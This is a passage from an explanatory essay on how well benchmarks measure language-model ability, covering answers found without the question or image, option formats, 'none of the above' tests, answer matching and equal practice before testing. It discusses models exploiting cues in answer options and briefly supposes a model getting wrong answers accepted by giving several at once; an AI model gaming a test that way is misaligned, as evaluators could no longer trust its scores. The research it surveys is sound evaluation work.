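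The checks in the study don't settle which came first. GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered the options in 42 items, for example by adding a duplicate or the word "banana", the models always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. These checks show that the traces are informative, but Balepur, Desai and Rudinger call them only soft evidence. The 2024 experiment is more helpful because the model had to write its question before choosing. However, it used older models, and a model could still favor an option while writing the question.

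Success without the question therefore doesn't show that a model used a shallow shortcut. Based on the traces, models could plausibly have succeeded in many cases by guessing the missing question, but we can't determine from them how many.

### Is it a flaw in the test or a skill?

Critics of multiple-choice benchmarks consider it a flaw when a model can find the answer without seeing the question, because the item then can't be measuring the understanding its author meant to test. Others argue that working out the missing question takes knowledge of the subject, so a model that does it has shown some of the ability the test is for.

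In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues used the second view to count shortcuts. They flagged an item only if a majority vote of three strong models picked the right answer from the options alone and the models inferred a different question from the original. This lowers the estimates considerably, from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA. They flagged 12% of MMLU and 31% of HellaSwag.

Removing the flagged items left the ranking of ten models unchanged. With all the benchmarks combined, the models were also about equally accurate on flagged and unflagged items when they could see the questions. If they had relied heavily on these shortcuts, we might expect the flagged items to be easier, but those items could be harder in other ways, so the result isn't conclusive. The counting method also has the same problem as the traces. If a model picks an option from a cue and then invents a matching question,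 a flawed item will look sound.

Both views seem partly right, because they address different questions. A benchmark designer has a problem if models can solve an item without its question, even if they solve it intelligently. But when a model correctly infers the missing question, that is evidence that pretraining has taught it real knowledge, along with a skill that works only when there are options to infer from. A doctor diagnosing a patient, for example, isn't given four options to work backwards from.

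A third explanation is that the item was in the model's training data, so the model can recall the question from the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for this in newer models by giving 12 of them the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asking them to write each missing question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and the weakest model on 9.3%. These rates measure something different from choices-only accuracy, because the models didn't have to pick an answer.

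The successes look more like inference than memory. Two AI raters read 120 of them, and both judged that 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither found a distinctive detail of the original in any of them. In a separate check, the models were given the first half of each of 180 questions and asked to complete it word for word. Only 10 of 2,160 attempts came close, even though the prompt named the dataset.

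Models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct (88.4%) than on the rest (81.0%). But when Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly. The simplest explanation is that some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, so the gap in accuracy doesn't show that models use the same inference in the ordinary test.

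### Image questions without the image

Removing the image is a natural way to test models that read images, since the image is supposed to be essential. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, without seeing the images.

A model may answer correctly with part of the question removed for two reasons. It may know the answer from pretraining, as when it estimates a refrigerator's height from the usual size of refrigerators. Or the test's answers may follow a pattern. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

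To separate patterns in a benchmark from knowledge gained in pretraining, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four-fifths of the benchmark's questions and answers and scored it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every question had a score, then subtracted the model's score before training. The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, so that test contains many patterns a model could learn. On MMMU the gain was roughly zero, so GPT-4o's success there probably comes mostly from knowledge it gained in pretraining.

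Patterns of this kind can also account for much of a model's improvement from training on similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions built from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Because the two gains are so close, the first is weak evidence that the model became much better at understanding space.

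*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks. Without the visual input, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. That figure overstates how much the text helps, because it isn't corrected for guessing. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that gets 80% right with the image and guesses at random without it would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy.

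Their stronger evidence is a small text-only model that they trained on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model can't have learned to read X-rays, so a good score on that benchmark doesn't require that ability.

The wording of the prompt affects these results. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model responding as if there were an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when asked to guess. The request to guess might also just make the model more cautious. Either way, a test that asks models to guess can underestimate how well they can answer from the text alone.

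One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, dropping every question that any of three models had got right, which left about a quarter of them. GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy benchmark then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter removes questions where a model's default guess is right and keeps those where it is wrong, so the new scores are biased downward. Asadi and colleagues say these scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

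Designers can also prevent the problem from the start. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs images for which the same question has opposite answers. A model that can't see the images gives the same answer to both, so it scores exactly 50%. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 at least once but only four on all three attempts, as we would expect if most of the successes were lucky guesses.

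The size of the problem depends heavily on the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports accuracies of 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it, mostly for older models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

### When the model can see the whole item

The main limitation of all these experiments is that they measure what a model does when part of the item is missing. Evaluation scores come from complete items, and a model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways if the teacher hides half of each example, but may learn the task properly from the full examples.

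To test this, they took sentence pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became right. In the earlier example, the new premise has the girl sitting on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert becomes true. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and get nearly all of the 600 edited pairs wrong.

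The model trained on both sentences got 75% to 90% right on most kinds of edit, but only 42% on pairs that changed from "open" to "true". It had learned to use the premise, even though the hypothesis alone would have been enough to answer many of its training examples. Some of its errors on the edited pairs may still come from cues in the hypothesis.

This was a small model by current standards, and the result doesn't hold everywhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested the same idea on more tasks and datasets, and included models that learned from examples in the prompt. It found that models given the full input may still rely on cues in only one part, depending on the task and the data.

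Swapping the question takes less work than rewriting it. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) pairs each question with the options from another, on the reasoning that a model that uses the question should then score at chance. That makes sense for a simple system that scores how well each option fits the question. But a chatbot might detect the mismatch and answer from the options alone, even if it would have used a matching question. Srikanth and Rudinger's edits avoid this problem because the edited items still make sense.

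Comparing scores with and without the question gives a rougher indication. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered without written reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that the models' ordinary scores may come from cues in the options. The gap widened noticeably when the models reasoned in writing, so they could use the questions. A wide gap shows that the question helps on some items, but a model could still rely on the options for the rest.

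A model's answer may not reveal whether it used the whole question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when a model gives a plausible answer with an image present, the answer doesn't show whether the model used the image. The study therefore looks for signs of image use in the model's internal activity. Its labels still come from comparing answers with and without the image, so they are only a proxy for whether the model used it.

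Changing a suspected cue is a more direct test. One ARC question is what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle. The edit exposed a shortcut, but only with the question hidden. To learn whether the shortcut contributes to the model's ordinary score, evaluators would have to make the same edit with the question shown.

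## Changing the answer format while keeping the content

Researchers can keep the question and change how the model has to answer. They can remove the options, reorder them or replace the correct one. A model that knows the answer should score about the same in every version, apart from lucky guesses, while one that relied on the options should do worse when they change.

### With and without options

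In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and economics. The models ranged from small open ones to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

Raman and colleagues mainly compared asking a question with its options to asking the same question alone. To make the comparison fair, they dropped multiple-choice questions that refer to their options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". This cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Most of the mathematics and programming questions were written for free answers, so they used existing multiple-choice versions, whose wrong options came from the mistakes of 60 open models.

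Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, nearly all of which scored over 90% with the options, while o3 scored 77% without them.

Guessing accounts for some of this. Suppose a model gets a share A_FT of the questions right in free text, where it sees no options. If options only allowed it to guess blindly at the rest, its expected accuracy on k-option questions would be A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. Raman and colleagues subtract this from the accuracy with options, A_MC, and call the difference exploitation:

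E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k] = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

A model might answer 90% of questions correctly with four options and 60% without them. Guessing at random on the 40% it missed without options would add 10 points, for a total of 70%. The remaining 20 points are the exploitation, E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

E is a poor way to rank models because strong models have less room to gain from seeing the options. A model that gets 77% without options can't have an E above about 0.17, even with a perfect score on four-option questions, while one that gets 40% could reach 0.45. Most of the reasoning models with the highest E had fewer than 32 billion parameters, which Raman and colleagues attribute partly to this limit.

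### What else the options provide

E includes every kind of help that options give, not just the cheating that the name "exploitation" suggests. For example, options show the expected precision. The grader for free answers rounded the correct answer to as many decimal places as the model had given, so if the correct answer was 2.67 and the model wrote 2.6667, it was marked wrong. The same model would have had no trouble picking 2.67 from a list.

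A model can also work out a slightly wrong answer and choose the nearest option. Raman and colleagues checked for this in cases where a model answered correctly with options but incorrectly without them. It explained about 23% of these cases for reasoning models, but 86% for one of the small Gemma models.

Options also let a model check its work. It can substitute each one into an equation to see which fits. This takes some algebra, but not the algebra needed to solve the equation. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models typically begin by solving the problem as if there were no options. If their answer isn't on the list, they try again or examine the options one by one. The list therefore exposes mistakes that a user with a real problem usually couldn't point out.

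Such checking seems harmless if the test is supposed to measure the ability to choose among proposed solutions, but misleading if it's supposed to measure the ability to find one. In either case, E = 0.20 doesn't mean that 20% of the answers came from shortcuts.

### Reasoning before the options appear

Researchers can separate some of these effects by changing when the options appear. Raman and colleagues had models reason about the question alone, then showed them the options and asked for a single letter. The models could still match their answers to the list, but they had little opportunity to work backwards from the options.

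They compared this with the ordinary format after subtracting what the model could get from the options alone:

E_QMC = (A_MC − A_options only) − (A_two-stage − 1/k)

Here the two-stage score counts a question as right if the model answered it correctly either in free text or after seeing the options. Suppose a model gets 90% in the ordinary format, 35% when shown only the four options, and 70% on the two-stage score. Then E_QMC is (0.90 − 0.35) − (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.10. These 10 points come from using the question and options together.

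All but one of the models tested this way had a positive E_QMC. The subtraction may understate the effect, since a model that can find the answer from the options alone might not do so when it also has the question. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is still a good guide to free-text performance, provided models finish reasoning before they see the options.

The test doesn't work properly on most reasoning models, because they start reasoning again when the options appear in the second stage. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are an exception, since users can switch off the models' reasoning for that stage. The Qwen3 models had a higher E_QMC than any of the non-reasoning models.

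### Removing the right answer

A model that picks whichever option fits best will fail when none of them is right. Raman and colleagues tested this with a "none of the above" option, which replaced the right answer in one of every k questions and a random wrong option in the others. Reasoning models that worked on the question before seeing these options scored 2 to 15 points lower than in the ordinary format.

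DeepSeek R1 70B, for instance, chose "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where that was the correct answer and picked a wrong option in the other 42%. When the right answer was on the list, it avoided "none of the above" 94% of the time.

Without the question, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, though it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests they often assumed the item was a trick question, where "none of the above" would be a common answer. That is a guess about what the test's author intended, much like the intent strategies in the 1965 taxonomy of test-wiseness.

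In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter version on older models. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every order of the options, which rules out most lucky guesses. They then replaced the right answer with "none of the above". GPT-4o chose that option on 60.3% of its remaining MMLU questions, and LLaMA 3 70B on only 22.6%.

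Wang and colleagues suggest that models choose the least incorrect option without classifying the others as false. But the models might just be avoiding the phrase "none of the above", as physics students do. To check, the researchers replaced the right answer with meaningless symbols and allowed the models to respond "no answer". GPT-4o gave that response 59.5% of the time, almost the same rate as before, so avoidance of the phrase is probably not the main cause.

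They also turned each option into a true-or-false question. GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right options but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones. This fits their explanation, although a general tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) automatically replaces a random option with "None of the above" in six benchmarks. It leaves questions that ask for the best answer unchanged, because removing the best option would make the second best correct. These are about 20% of MMLU questions. The average score of 18 open models fell by 12.2 points, with individual falls between 7.3 and 19.7. This is a large drop, since on a four-option benchmark the right answer disappears from at most a quarter of the questions. If all the loss came from those questions, accuracy on them would have dropped by about 49 percentage points.

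A fall of this size shows that the scores depend on the right answer being among the options. The models may still have learned enough about the subject to prefer the right answer when it is listed, but not enough to reject every alternative when it isn't. The new format can also overstate knowledge, because a test-taker who can rule out the three remaining options gets the mark for "none of the above" without knowing the answer.

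### Option letters and order

Reordering the options is a smaller change than any of these edits, because the question and the options keep their wording. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA-30B, an early open model, scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. With all the right answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been 14 points ahead on the original test.

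People guessing at a multiple-choice question prefer middle positions. Models also favor some options over others, and Zheng and colleagues tested whether this bias is toward positions or letters. They first shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last, but this barely reduced the bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, most of the bias disappeared, so the model mainly preferred certain letters. Other models also had a position bias, but it varied irregularly.

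One remedy is to ask each question several times with the options rotated and average the results. With four options, four rotations are enough to pair every option with every letter once. A cheaper remedy is to estimate the model's preference for each letter from a small sample of rotated questions, then divide it out. Zheng and colleagues assume that

P(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P_belief(option)

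Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.40, but its baseline probabilities for these letters, regardless of content, are 0.40 and 0.20. Dividing each answer's probability by its letter's baseline gives 1.25 for A and 2 for B, so the corrected choice is B.

A preference for one answer letter is a useful shortcut only on tests where that letter is correct more often than the others. When the answer key is balanced, the preference mostly adds errors. Its origin is unclear. If it came directly from how often each letter is correct in the pretraining text, models trained on the same text should share it, but Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes in the same family.

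### Harder wrong options

Benchmark designers often respond to high scores by adding more wrong options and making them more tempting. In MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional options. Raman and colleagues compared it with MMLU by giving models the options without the questions and correcting for guessing. MMLU-Pro was harder for most models to exploit, but two Mistral models did better on it than on MMLU.

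Chandak and colleagues got a more worrying result by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. On held-out questions, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Corrected for guessing, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores are 0.19 and 0.34. MMLU-Pro's extra options seem to have made the right answer easier to spot, perhaps because a person wrote it and a language model wrote many of the others.

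The two results are compatible because a benchmark can contain a pattern that models don't yet use. Without the training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro. But developers train new models on questions like those in benchmarks, so a pattern that few models use today might inflate scores later.

Cleaning up a benchmark may also fail to stop models from answering without the question. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce this problem, and models do score lower on it when prompted with only the options. But after training, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 93% on GoldenSwag from the options alone, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA's creators responded to criticism by cutting each question to two options, but the trained model still scored 83% without seeing the question.

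### Letting the model write the answer

Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the options altogether. Their method, answer matching, has three steps:

1. The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. A second model receives the question, that answer and the reference answer.
3. The second model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

The second model doesn't need to solve the problem, so it can be small. Chandak and colleagues tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition math questions, because a rule-based program can reliably check free-form answers to them. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

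| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B on MATH | Agreement with the checker (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| A much larger model judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Lucky guesses can't explain the low figure for multiple choice. The tested model got about 52% of the problems right in free text. If having four options had only let it guess blindly on the rest, it would have got another 12% of all the problems right, and π would have been about 0.75. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right only with options.

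Questions with verbal answers have no automatic checker, so people graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent models graded responses, they agreed with the human graders nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other. Without options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the ranking of models changed on both benchmarks. The change in ranking matters more than the lower scores, because benchmarks are mainly used to compare models. Grading by a model, called answer matching, cost no more than multiple choice, since models write less when they have no options to consider.

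Answer matching has drawbacks too. Many questions are too vague without their options, and removing those questions left fewer than half of the items, with a larger share from science and mathematics. The method also doesn't suit tasks with many acceptable answers. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get wrong answers accepted, for example by giving several answers at once. Training models to do well under answer matching might teach them to do this.

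Lower scores after the answer options are removed don't prove that the higher scores came from shortcuts. People also find it easier to recognize an answer than to recall it, and recognition takes some knowledge. Questions without options are the better test mainly because users rarely supply options.

### Cues that point to the wrong answer

Removing a cue makes an item harder for a test-taker who relied on it, but accuracy can also drop for other reasons. A cue that points to the wrong answer gives a clearer result, because a test-taker with the skill gets the right answer, one who guesses scores at chance, and one who follows the cue scores below chance.

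The best-known example is HANS, a 2019 test by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen of whether models can judge if one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually followed from it. HANS includes pairs that break this rule. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't imply that the judge thanked the lawyer. Models such as BERT did well on ordinary test items but usually gave the wrong answer when the rule failed. They had learned the rule while training on the task, so the result is little evidence of what they had learned from pretraining alone.

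Raman and colleagues found a similar pattern by accident. When they showed models only the answer options, some non-reasoning models scored below chance, mostly on benchmarks originally written for free answers. Many of the wrong options in those benchmarks were other models' mistakes, and something about them seems to have made the tested models more likely to choose them. An average across benchmarks might hide this, because a cue that helps on one benchmark can hurt on another.

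### Formats that hide competence

Answer options can make a model look better than it is, but an unfamiliar or demanding format can make it look worse. Messick called the second effect construct-irrelevant difficulty. Developmental psychologists know this problem well, since confusing instructions can make a child fail a test.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One test used pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easy format, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. In the demanding format, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical.

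The Pythia and OLMo models usually gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, but they did hardly better than chance when asked a question about grammar. They had learned the pattern from predicting text but couldn't use it to answer the question. Across all the models, the gap between the two formats tended to shrink as models got larger.

Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training. They gave it passages with the last word missing and measured the probability it assigned to that word, either directly or after asking what word was most likely to come next. The direct measure rose quickly and levelled off, while the measure that used the question rose more slowly. Someone who used only the question would conclude that the model learned to predict these words much later than it did.

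A second comparison is harder to interpret. Hu and Frank gave the models number puzzles and either let them write the answer or compared the probabilities they assigned to a few possible answers. Small models did much better with the second method. But a model that knows nothing would get some puzzles right by chance with the second method and almost none with the first, so guessing explains part of the gap. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, because chance is 50% in both formats.

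The best format also depends on the task. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models on the same questions with lettered options and with cloze scoring, giving no solved examples in either case. The averages differed greatly.

| Benchmark | Task | Lettered options | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Answer school science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
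| MMLU | Answer questions in 57 subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choose how a description continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Complete a practical instruction | 60.3% | 78.0% |

When scored on lettered options alone, these models were barely above the 25% chance level on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze scoring works better there because models learn to continue text in pretraining. Giving the models up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps but usually didn't close them. Evaluators face the same problem when they recast cloze benchmarks as multiple choice to compare old and new models.

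The format that gives the higher score isn't necessarily the more accurate measure. On HellaSwag, cloze scoring may partly reward a preference for the style of the human-written endings. On MATH, cloze scoring agreed with the checker barely more than expected by chance, probably because the model can't work through a problem before its answer is scored.

Lee and colleagues then trained a classifier to choose the better format for each question. It raised average accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, which asks models to fill a gap in a sentence, by 6 to 7 points over the better single format. They interpret this gain as evidence of hidden ability. However, the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer, so if a model tends to choose A, the classifier could learn to pick the lettered format whenever A is correct. On WinoGrande, which has only two options, it raised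 the smallest Qwen3 model from 52.9% to 81.2%. Such a leak is a more plausible explanation for that jump than hidden ability. The scores in the table don't depend on the classifier.

### Training on several formats

If a model knows an answer but can give it only in one format, training on other formats should help. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each version had three paraphrases and counted as solved if a model got at least two right. No question appeared in both the training and the test set.

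| Training of GLM4-9B | Solved in all four formats | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.08% | 47.7% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 12.09% | 53.2% | 26.6% |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 16.95% to 17.75% | 51.1% to 51.6% | 30.7% |
| Every question in all formats | 19.61% | 52.7% | 34.2% |

The second and third rows used the same amount of training data, so comparing them is fairest. Practice on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by more than 5 points but didn't increase the number of questions the model could answer in every format. We would expect this if the model had mainly become better at taking multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice score would have concluded that the model had gained knowledge.

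Training on several formats probably helped the model use knowledge it already had, since the test questions were new to it. The model may also have learned some related facts, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, full multi-format training raised accuracy on open questions only from 23.4% to 24.6%.

Liu and colleagues also report that the share of questions solved in at least one format rose from 76.7% to 92.2%. This figure is much less informative because guessing inflates it. A model that guesses at random on each paraphrase solves half of the true-or-false versions. If it also guessed on the four-option questions, it would solve about 58% of the questions in at least one format.

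### Tasks that offer no options

Some tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof, have no answer list to exploit and require much more than a short answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

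A formal proof could still pass for the wrong reason if it proved a slightly different statement or relied on an unproved assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how they ruled this out. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that statement. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

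No cue in the wording of the Riemann Hypothesis could have produced Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof, and Claude couldn't have memorized it, since nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence of competence than any multiple-choice score. But it is a single success, so we can't infer from it how often Claude would succeed on other problems. Claude also didn't work alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

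Proof assistants can't check most work, so people have to grade it. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that models have to gather context, use tools and meet the same standards as human employees. Hong and colleagues write that benchmarks can overstate such abilities, partly because they favor tasks that are easy to grade and partly because developers sometimes train models for them, much as schools prepare students for the SAT.

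Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index therefore does not measure something that matters for this work.

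One possible reason is that GPT-6.2 Astra relies more on shortcuts for its benchmark scores. But the two models might have equally real skills on the benchmarks and differ in abilities the benchmarks don't cover, such as judging which findings are important. The tasks also come from one organization, and a different employer might rank the models differently.

We can't determine from the proof or Epoch's results how much pretraining contributed. The models were trained further after pretraining, and Lean proofs are well suited to training that rewards checkable answers. The models also reasoned at length and used tools, and Claude had a mathematician's guidance. Any of these could account for much of the success, or for the 17-point gap. Hu and Frank's experiments reflect pretraining more directly because they used base models, but their tasks were far simpler. To measure what pretraining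 contributes to difficult work, researchers would need to compare models with different pretraining but the same later training.

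## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Evaluators can't give existing models the same pretraining, but they can train every model on the same practice questions just before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) call this train-before-test in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The practice should remove a model's lead if that lead comes only from having seen more questions of that type, but not if it comes from something the practice doesn't teach.

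### Newer and older models with equal pretraining

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, introduced the method to find out why newer models outscored older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. They suspected that developers were using their knowledge of evaluations to prepare models without training them on the test's own items, a practice they call training on the test task. For example, the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed instructions and responses into their pretraining text. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures led to the best benchmark scores. Developers began reporting such practices in late 2023.

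Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore compared models from before and after November 2023. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems. They estimated each model's pretraining compute, in arithmetic operations, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this formula, Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B is almost nine times larger but was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, so it took about 8 × 10²³.

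They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is compute and r is chance level. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches c, then rises by α for each further unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones with the same compute. ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain.

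Newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model, training it further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Each model went through each set three times. The older models improved a great deal, often from chance level, and the newer ones only a little. Afterward, the newer models' lead, θ, was close to zero on both tests and no longer statistically significant.

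The evidence for equality is stronger on MMLU than on GSM8K. In a second analysis with a slightly different equation, the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K was 0.000 with a standard error of 0.032, so a true difference of six points in either direction, about a third of the original gap, would fit the data. On MMLU the standard error was 0.009.

The practice probably didn't close the gap by harming the newer models. It did lower the scores of Qwen 2 and several other recent models until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes a model. But when they gave each newer model the learning rate that suited it best and left the older models' rates alone, θ on MMLU only moved from −0.005 to 0.005.

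Equal practice also changed how the models ranked. On GSM8K, they moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 models were ahead of the Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models, an older family, did no better than chance. Afterward, all three families had about the same accuracy for the same compute.

Rankings can also differ from one benchmark to another. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 without practice. This statistic is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, and at 0.52, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Practice made the rankings more consistent, as we would expect if unequal preparation had been distorting them. A customer who won't adapt a model may care more about its score without practice. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend their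 method for judging what a model could achieve after adaptation.

### What the newer models were better at

Newer and older models differ in many ways besides preparation, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They trained a copy of each one on the practice set. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. When both groups then received further practice, the lead disappeared. Practice can therefore produce a gap of that size, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the gap between newer and older models.

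Newer models had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same items with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Practice on multiple-choice questions removed this lead too. Switching MMLU to cloze scoring made the newer models' lead disappear without any practice.

If the newer models had memorized the test items or knew more, they should have led under cloze scoring as well. Since they didn't, it is more likely that they were better at answering lettered questions. However, cloze scores on MMLU and ARC tend to be low, which could hide a difference in knowledge. HellaSwag doesn't have this problem, because models usually score higher on it with cloze scoring than with letters.

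Practice didn't remove every gap between newer and older models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead vanished on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of reasoning, but it shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest problems in MATH. The newer models may really be better at these last two. But the practice questions mostly had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten, so the models had hardly practiced answering with the letters E to J.

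To test this, the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question. The lead that remained after practice fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The guessing formula predicts about half of that fall, because more of the score comes from luck when there are fewer options. The same difference in knowledge that gives a 2.4-point lead with ten options would give a 2.0-point lead with four. The unfamiliar letters can therefore explain only a small part of the lead.

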